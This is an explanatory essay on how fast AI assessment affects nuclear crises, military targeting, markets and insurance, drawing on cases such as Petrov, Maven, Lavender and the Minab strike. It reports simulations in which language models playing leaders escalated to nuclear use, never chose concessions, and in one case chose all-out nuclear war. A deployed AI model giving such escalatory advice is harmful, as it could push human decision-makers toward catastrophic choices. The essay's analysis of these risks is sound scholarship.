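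Faster assessment could affect these numbers through surveillance. Nuclear powers rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive an attack and strike back, which keeps F high for a potential attacker. Horowitz describes the fear that software could combine data from drones and undersea sensors fast enough to track these forces almost in real time. He doubts this would make a successful attack likely, because launchers keep moving while the attacker relays their positions and sends its weapons. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of destroying them all (0.95^20). At 99% each, the chance is 82%. But leaders who believe a rival can find their launchers have the same reason to hurry whether or not the belief is true.

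### The race in tempo

A government may also fear that it will lose a war, even one that begins without surprise, because its people take longer to decide. Suppose each side can keep a pause in which people review the machine's assessment before acting, or drop it. The table gives invented values for how well things turn out for one side, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival keeps its pause | Rival drops its pause |
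|---|---|---|
| We keep ours | 3 | 1 |
| We drop ours | 4 | 2 |

A side scores one point more by dropping the pause, whatever its rival does. If both sides reason this way, both drop it and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma exists only if speed gives a large advantage. If the slower side can withstand the first attack and still respond, there is less harm in being slow and less benefit in being fast. If the payoffs of 1 and 4 both become 2.5, for example, keeping the pause is the better choice whatever the rival does.

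Johnson expects militaries to turn to AI in pursuit of first-mover advantage. He classes AI systems as tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, meaning that they have little slack when something fails. If two such systems faced each other, a malfunction in one would trigger a response from the other.

Horowitz describes how fast conventional war could lead to nuclear war. Leaders may fear losing so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To save time, they might then remove a check on nuclear launch, either by planning to fire before incoming missiles land (launch on warning) or by giving lower commanders advance authority to fire.

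He also gives reasons to doubt that governments will do this. Militaries want weapons that work and that they control, and they test new systems strictly. Leaders dislike limiting their own options. Nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war that quickly goes badly. These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons. They do less to prevent a race in conventional war, where a mistake is less harmful and commanders gain more from acting quickly.

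### Less time for second thoughts

According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and weigh a response. Hypersonic glide weapons could leave them less than ten minutes. The defender detects these weapons later because they manoeuvre around sensors and defences; they don't fly much faster than older intercontinental missiles.

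In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American government had days to decide how to respond. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options came up early and were later discarded by the president's advisers. Recordings of their meetings run to 43 hours. When time is short, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, much as hurried people in the alien-medicine experiment settled on the first recommendation they saw.

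*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* similarly argues that time pressure favours feelings over analysis. Having to persuade a cabinet or a parliament might force leaders to think a decision through, but those who rule with few institutional checks don't have to do so.

Diplomacy also takes time. A government can show restraint by holding its fire for a day, but the gesture works only if the rival waits long enough to notice it. A message has to reach the other side, and someone there has to decide whether it is sincere. If both sides respond within minutes, they could exchange fire several times before the first message gets an answer.

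### How faster analysis could give time back

Hypersonic weapons shorten the warning. Faster assessment of that warning does the opposite, because it uses up less of the time that remains:

time to decide = warning time − time to assess the alarm − time to carry out the order

If a leader has 20 minutes of warning, and assessment takes 8 minutes and carrying out an order takes 4, she has 8 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, she has 14. With only 10 minutes of warning, the 8-minute assessment would leave her no time to decide, while the 2-minute one would leave 4 minutes. Horowitz makes this case for using AI in early warning: recognizing a launch faster could give leaders time to deliberate and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false alarm.

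The extra minutes could also allow a second check. For example, a warning system might catch every attack but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, in a period when a real attack comes on one day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, it would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so any single alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. A second sensor, equally accurate and independent of the first, would confirm the real attack but only one false alarm in 1,000, so an alarm that both sensors report is about 99% likely to be real. If the second check takes longer than the leader has, she must decide on the first alarm alone, when the chance that it is real is still about 9%.

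A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Two programs trained on the same simulations might both mistake the same unusual event for a launch. A rival or a third party might also deceive or hack them.

People also have to trust the software to the right degree. Horowitz expects them to trust a new technology more than its performance warrants at first, which invites automation bias, and less than it warrants later. When trust is too high, an officer might believe a false alarm like the one Petrov questioned in 1983. When it is too low, an officer might dismiss software that has correctly identified an alarm as false.

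Faster assessment saves time, but not necessarily for the leader. If a military uses it to plan a faster response, the leader has no more time to decide than before. The argument for faster analysis therefore depends on procedures that reserve the extra minutes for judgement. Horowitz himself says there is too little experience with AI in nuclear systems to settle the question with evidence.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

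In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the early Cold War. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and then chose both a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, which Payne had ranked on a scale that the models couldn't see:

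- Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture at −5 to complete surrender at −95.
- At zero, all forces returned to their positions before the crisis.
- Values from 3 to 100 covered diplomatic and economic pressure and conventional war.
- Values from 125 to 350 covered nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats.
- At 450, the player made a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Higher values brought wider strikes and threats against cities, up to an all-out nuclear attack at 1,000.

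Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), counting every action at 450 or above. Two options in that range, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities, so the figure could somewhat overstate how many games included an actual nuclear strike.

The 95% figure is the share of games in which models used nuclear weapons at least once, but AI Frontiers repeats it as if they had used them 95% of the time. The 329 turns contained 658 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and the final turns could have added at most 42, so such actions made up no more than about one choice in nine.

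All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident. In the prompts, Payne invited the models to consider telling the rival, but none explicitly did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Two fast military systems could have the same problem if one malfunctioned, since its owner might have no quick and believable way to explain the malfunction.

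Escalation rarely made the other side back down. The rival de-escalated 25% of the time after actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 out of 28) in an appendix. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which the models chose 45 times.

Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules of the game explain part of it. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so making concessions mostly meant choosing to lose. The players also read in their scenarios that they would lose allies, status or their regime if they backed down.

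The models did not all respond in the same way to a scenario close to Schelling's problem, in which players were told that the rival was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, on the grounds that the chance to strike first was closing. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions because it rated the intelligence as too uncertain to act on, and it eventually won.

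### Deadlines are not speed

In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 took an action at 450 or above 17% of the time. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it did so every time. Payne suspects that the model's training had taught it restraint that gave way once defeat was certain.

The deadlines in these games limited the number of turns and didn't shorten the time the models had to think on each one, so their effect isn't good evidence about haste. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. The scenarios with deadlines included one about a first strike and another in which players knew their regime would fall if they lost. Both would make escalation more likely even without a time limit.

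Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025) isolated one kind of urgency more cleanly. He asked a small OpenAI model to rate, from 0 to 100, whether it would order a military intervention. He varied seven details in each of five scenarios, including whether the opportunity would close soon or stay open for a year, and ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. A closing opportunity made no significant difference in most scenarios.

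The two results conflict in a sense, but Chupilkin gave older models a single decision with no opponent to respond, while Payne's models lost the game when the deadline passed. Chupilkin also found that more advanced models gave more weight to an opportunity that was about to close. Neither study tested whether assessing a threat faster leads to more escalation.

### Advice that might reach a leader

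Payne reports that in earlier simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' responses.

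Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with human players matters because Payne's games had none, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation in them came from the models and how much from rules that rewarded it. Experts playing the same games might also have used nuclear weapons often, knowing that nobody would die, or they might have made concessions, which the models never did.

Such games are better evidence of the advice a leader might receive than of what leaders would do. If a government asked one of these models for options in a crisis, the answer might include no concessions, and the leader would have to think of them herself. The advice would also depend on which model the government used. In Chupilkin's tests, the average score in favour of intervention was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A staff that consulted only one of them would not know how much the other's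 answer differed.

Even this is indirect evidence. Payne's models played leaders who had to win, and a model asked to advise a cautious president might suggest something else. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may also behave differently. No person in these games decided how far to follow the advice, and nobody knows whether a president with a room full of advisers would be swayed as much as the savers in the pension experiment were.

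Human leaders also have reasons for restraint that a model may lack. Payne mentions the intense fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. He adds that the historical record is too short to show how strong human restraint is, since no crisis between great powers has led to the use of nuclear weapons.

### Threats that no one can call off

Automation could also make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader who threatens to answer an attack with nuclear weapons may back down after the attack, and the rival knows this. Schelling argued that a side can gain by limiting its own freedom to back down. A machine set to retaliate automatically would limit that freedom, because no one would have to decide to carry out the threat.

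Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. If so, a government might choose automation to make its threats more credible to a rival, even if its own people could decide quickly enough.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that had some of these features. Horowitz says that accounts of it differ, but according to most, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. This would have discouraged an enemy from trying to win by killing the Soviet leadership. But a false detection combined with a communications failure could have started a war.

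An automatic threat is safe only while nothing sets it off by mistake. If it prevents most deliberate attacks but adds a small chance each year of an accidental one, it could make war less likely in any one crisis but more likely over several decades.

### If the launch decision stays human

AI Frontiers argues that governments won't let AI control nuclear launches. Rivals could manipulate the software's inputs, there are no past nuclear wars to train it on, and laws and agreements already call for human control. The political reasons are probably stronger. Elected leaders would face public outrage, and authoritarian ones are even less willing to give up power. Militaries also have little need for AI in launch decisions, since nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none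 for nuclear decisions.

The article is convincing about who would give the order, but less so in claiming that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The experiments on advice showed that a machine can shift people's judgement without replacing it. A president could make the launch decision herself and still base it on a briefing that gives a 95% chance of an attack, without knowing that software produced the figure or how.

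AI Frontiers argues that the greater danger is how AI affects decision-makers, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. In earlier arms races, a country could fall behind and still feel fairly safe. China, for example, has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. But many leaders believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate, so even a small gap can frighten them.

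They are also likely to misjudge the gap. Intelligence agencies can count a rival's ships and missiles, but they can't measure how well its software will perform in battle, so each side may think it is ahead. If both governments believe they have a 70% chance of winning, at least one is overconfident. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* cites simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack, because they expected to win.

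Horowitz expects the danger to differ between countries. The more confident a government is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed. He therefore suggests that automation might tempt North Korea, or even Pakistan, more than the United States. If a strong country gets better at tracking a weaker rival's launchers, it could push that rival towards faster, less reliable systems and so increase the risk to itself.

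## What has happened where fast machine assessments are already in use?

No government has yet gone through a nuclear crisis with AI assessing the threat, but armies, stock markets and insurers already make decisions at the pace of their software. As that pace rises, an organisation has to put more people on checking, spend less time on each check or leave some assessments unchecked. Reviewer capacity is the number of decisions that the available people can properly check in a given time. To keep up, an organisation needs this many on duty:

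people needed = decisions per hour × hours per check

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times. A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. If one person took two hours to check each target, about 84 people would have to be on duty around the clock, or some 250 in three eight-hour shifts. Ten people on duty around the clock could check only 120 of the 1,000.

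The table gives the number of people on duty for other speeds, and for a staff that has four days instead of one:

| Time per check | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1,000 targets in four days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 21 |
| 8 hours | 334 | 84 |

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that American planners started that morning with a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that people had looked at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how much fresh checking a given staff could do, but doesn't describe what the staff did.

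### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. About five minutes after the first warning, he told them it was a false alarm, according to his 1999 interview with The Washington Post.

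Petrov was right. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile exhaust. Petrov said he had doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he didn't fully trust the new satellite system.

Petrov's first reason shows what a person can add to a machine's assessment. In the invented warning system from the discussion of nuclear crises, a single alarm had about a 9% chance of being real, or odds of about one to ten. If false alarms always show a handful of missiles, but a real attack would look that small only once in 50 times, the odds fall to about one to 500. Petrov did something like this in his head, using knowledge of how wars start that his computers did not take into account.

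Petrov's case can't prove that a human in the loop prevents disaster, though it is often told as if it does. Petrov didn't control any missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm it before acting. He also told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were soldiers trained to give and obey orders. If he was right about them, the outcome depended on which officer was on duty.

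### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which detects and tracks aircraft automatically, had tracked the airliner correctly. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had just taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used.

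The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the system's recordings, which showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors in the control room told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

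The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the errors largely to stress and to unconscious distortion of the data, with people who expected an attack reading the figures as signs of one. Several of the crew seem never to have taken in the machine's output, which differs from algorithm aversion, where people consider the output and reject it. The equipment made this easier, because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Sailors had to read it as a changing number on a small display and work out the trend themselves.

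Aegis measured the airliner's height, speed and codes correctly, but it didn't judge what the pilots intended to do. The airliner was flying towards a warship in the middle of a battle and its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings, so a program with a simple rule about such aircraft might have fired too. The case therefore doesn't show that the ship should have left the decision to Aegis.

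Both Petrov and the sailors interpreted their screens according to what they expected an attack to look like. This helped Petrov avoid the machine's error but led the sailors to miss its correct answer. Two cases cannot show which happens more often, particularly as both are famous because of how they ended.

### Fourteen seconds in the futures market

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

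According to the regulators, a large investment fund had decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program whose only rule was to sell at a pace equal to 9% of all trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which the fund had made partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

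The rule created feedback. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands once in a minute, the program's 9% share is 900. If the same contracts change hands five times in that minute, its share is 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy.

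In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A person could hardly have read the figures in that time, let alone worked out that the volume reflected so little net buying. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic five-second trading halt. The confusion lasted longer in individual shares, and a few trades went through at a cent or at $100,000 a share.

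People made the important judgement beforehand, when they chose a rule that ignored the price. The exchange disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the fund's sale was too small a part of the day's trading to explain the fall. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with pushing prices down with orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. It is still unclear how much the fund, Sarao and nervousness about Greek debt that week each contributed to the fall, and whether slower traders would have avoided a crash or only prolonged it.

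### Lavender

Nobody had time to approve anything during the flash crash, whereas reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe people who formally approved each case but spent only seconds on it. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

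By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks. A check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons or the raw data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and handled dozens a day.

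At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At one hour each, it would take about 18 years of full-time work. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking whether each target is male would take up a person's time but find very few of these errors, because it doesn't test the part of the assessment most likely to be wrong.

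The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. Both accounts could be partly true, since tired officers may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. No independent inquiry has published records that would settle the dispute. The 37,000 figure counts the people marked and doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

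### The school in Minab

In the best-documented recent case, AI's role is also the hardest to establish. On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April and withdrew an earlier official figure of 168, which many reports still repeat.

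President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had carried out the strike, and his administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported the same month that military investigators had already concluded otherwise. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

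The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry. Most of what is publicly known about its findings comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, which drew on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation. The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on an AI system.

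#### A record that nobody corrected

The school had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A wall was built between the two some time from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A 2018 commercial satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey, and the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

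One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the database from which the military draws its targets, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases are also not linked to the target database. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

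The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. Either the images were too poor to show the markings, or people looked at them without asking whether the label was still correct.

According to The New Indian Express, the site's reviewers included intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each caught 80% of errors independently, only about one error in 3,000 (0.2^5) would get past all five. But if all five take the label from the same database, they are likely to miss the same error, and five reviews give little more protection than one.

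#### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System is a program made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, suggests targets and weapons, and helps staff rank them. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on such lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

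Accounts differ on how much of this a language model did. Military Times writes that Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of the system, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows what, if anything, the model produced about the school.

The most important finding here is that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to warn them about old records and contradictions in the intelligence. Torpey notes that it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people who know the company's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality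 of the data.

If both accounts are right, each side left the checking to the other. As the officials describe it, staff at Central Command treated the absence of a warning as meaningful, although the machine had no function for giving one. The experiments on advice didn't test this form of automation bias, because their participants overrated answers that the machine did give.

Palantir has since added such a function. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. So software could probably have helped to catch the error in Minab. But staff now have a better reason to rely on the function, and the damage will be greater when it misses something.

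#### The schedule and the staff

Politicians, as well as the software, put staff under time pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and talks with Iran collapsed shortly before it. According to officials in a Bloomberg report cited by The New Indian Express, staff therefore had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that the lists gained hundreds of new locations in the final weeks. The school may not have been one of them, because planners had probably listed the compound years before.

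Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Under the capacity formula, ten people reviewing 1,000 targets over four twelve-hour days would have had about 29 minutes per target, and one person would have had just under three. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg linked the team's absence to decisions about its role as well as to the cuts, so a team of ten might not have seen the site either. It is also not known whether Central Command carried out target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target and was optional at the time.

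#### Human error or misplaced trust?

Many people with experience of targeting blame human handling of the data. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error was more likely, Gizmodo reported. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said people had failed to notice changes in the images or to record what was public knowledge. They thought software that can take in far more information would have been less likely to make that mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

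The September findings contradict this less than the headlines suggest. The officials in March were explaining where the wrong label came from, and the evidence still points to people and an old database. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody caught the error, and they named trust in Maven as one of several causes. Human error may have put the school on the list, and reliance on software may have helped keep it there.

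Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are of little use for this question because they measure how well the system recognises things in images, and in Minab the coordinates and the label were already in the database.

Two more hours with the same record and the same images might not have saved the school. But searching a public map takes about a minute, so one person could have checked 1,000 targets in 17 hours, or about two days of work. Even after the cuts, there was enough capacity for this check. Someone had to think it was necessary, though, and everyone who reviewed the site was confident of what it was.

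A slower campaign would probably still have made this more likely, because people who aren't in a hurry have more chances to question a label and ask a colleague. It would also have spread the strikes over more days, and the school might have been empty when it was hit. Parents told reporters that they had half an hour or less between the first notice that the school was closing and the strike. But any effect of a slower campaign is speculation. To isolate Maven's effect, investigators would need to know what the same staff would have done with the same list and deadline but no software, and nobody has published evidence of that kind.

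The Pentagon could settle at least some of these points by releasing its report on the Iran school strike. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). A Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the report's release. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account agrees with him, but what its sources said about misplaced trust could be true even if a person formally made the decision.

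### Somalia before and after Maven

Judging whether a targeting system makes war more or less dangerous for civilians requires comparing many strikes with and without it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military tried out an early version of Maven, and found no evidence that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

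Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces, and at least 25 civilian deaths, in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. In the two years after, Airwars documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths.

Most of the rise in documented civilian deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. Before Maven there were about 0.39 documented deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike, to about 0.52. This is the pattern to expect if faster assessment leads to more decisions without making each one safer.

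One would also expect this from a change of policy. In the same period, the United States declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, loosened its rules for choosing targets and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the software, so it doesn't show that Maven caused any of the deaths. It does count against the claim that AI targeting has been shown to protect civilians, since a large benefit should have shown up in the deaths per strike, unless the looser rules cancelled it out.

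### Insurance claims and computer code

Approval in seconds also happens outside war. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors could reject the claims that didn't match in batches, without opening the patients' files.

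At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors over those two months. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for any kind of reading, so it measures how long it takes to sign.

Cigna rejects the allegation. It says the program is simple sorting software without AI, applies to common, low-cost procedures, and keeps nobody from getting care, since the review happens after treatment. Patients who sued the company argue that state law entitles them to a doctor's individual judgement. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, and a plain mismatch between two codes may need little thought. But the doctors would have had trouble learning of their mistakes. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor who signed 1,000 wrong rejections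 would hear about at most about 50 of them, long afterwards.

The evidence from software development is more encouraging. In a study reported by He and colleagues in July 2026, 802 developers working with AI doubled their output while their revert rate, the share of changes later undone, stayed flat. That rate should have risen if people had stopped checking and let in more bad code. The result suggests that making more decisions per person need not make them worse.

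If output doubles and the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverted changes also doubles. Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody has noticed, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

Programmers have advantages that the planners at Central Command lacked. They can run automatic tests on a change before accepting it, they often learn within hours that something has broken, and they can usually restore the old version. These conditions are close to those under which Kahneman and Klein would trust a person's intuition, and most errors also do little harm.

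## If people judge complex risks poorly, why keep them in the decision?

Programmers can let a few mistakes through because they can usually undo them. Where nobody can undo a mistake, it might be safer to let software decide alone if it is more accurate than people. The evidence so far suggests that people misjudge complex risks and, when hurried, accept a machine's errors along with its correct answers.

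### Formulas against experts

The case for removing people from decisions is older than AI. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. The formulas, which added up a few recorded facts using fixed weights, did as well as the experts or better in nearly every study.

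William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Even experienced experts were less accurate. The mechanical methods were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in only 6 to 16%. In the rest, experts and formulas were about equally accurate, which also favours formulas because they cost less and work faster.

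People judge complex risks poorly partly because they are inconsistent. A doctor may give two different opinions on the same scan, while a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts.

### Person and machine together

Many organisations hope to avoid choosing between people and machines by having a person decide with a machine's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this approach using 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

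People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between options, although the gain in creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

One of the experiments shows how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answer every time.

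If people and AI made errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 95% on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% on the reviews. People came close to that limit only on the birds, the task they were good at. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever had scored higher, and when the two are about equal, the higher score is partly luck. An organisation has to choose before it knows the scores. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the loss was not detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

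It has, however, reappeared in research on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Only 171 of the results came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The new figure is therefore less certain than the old one.

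### Machines that bet and forecast

Meehl's formulas needed someone to choose and record the facts, whereas language models can take on a problem described in words. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models and 360 people on three standard laboratory tasks, with 120 people for each task.

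In one task, players drew cards from four decks without knowing that the two most tempting decks lost money in the long run. All five models beat the human players. In another task, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. Three models beat the people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. In the last task, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed during the task, and most of the models beat the people.

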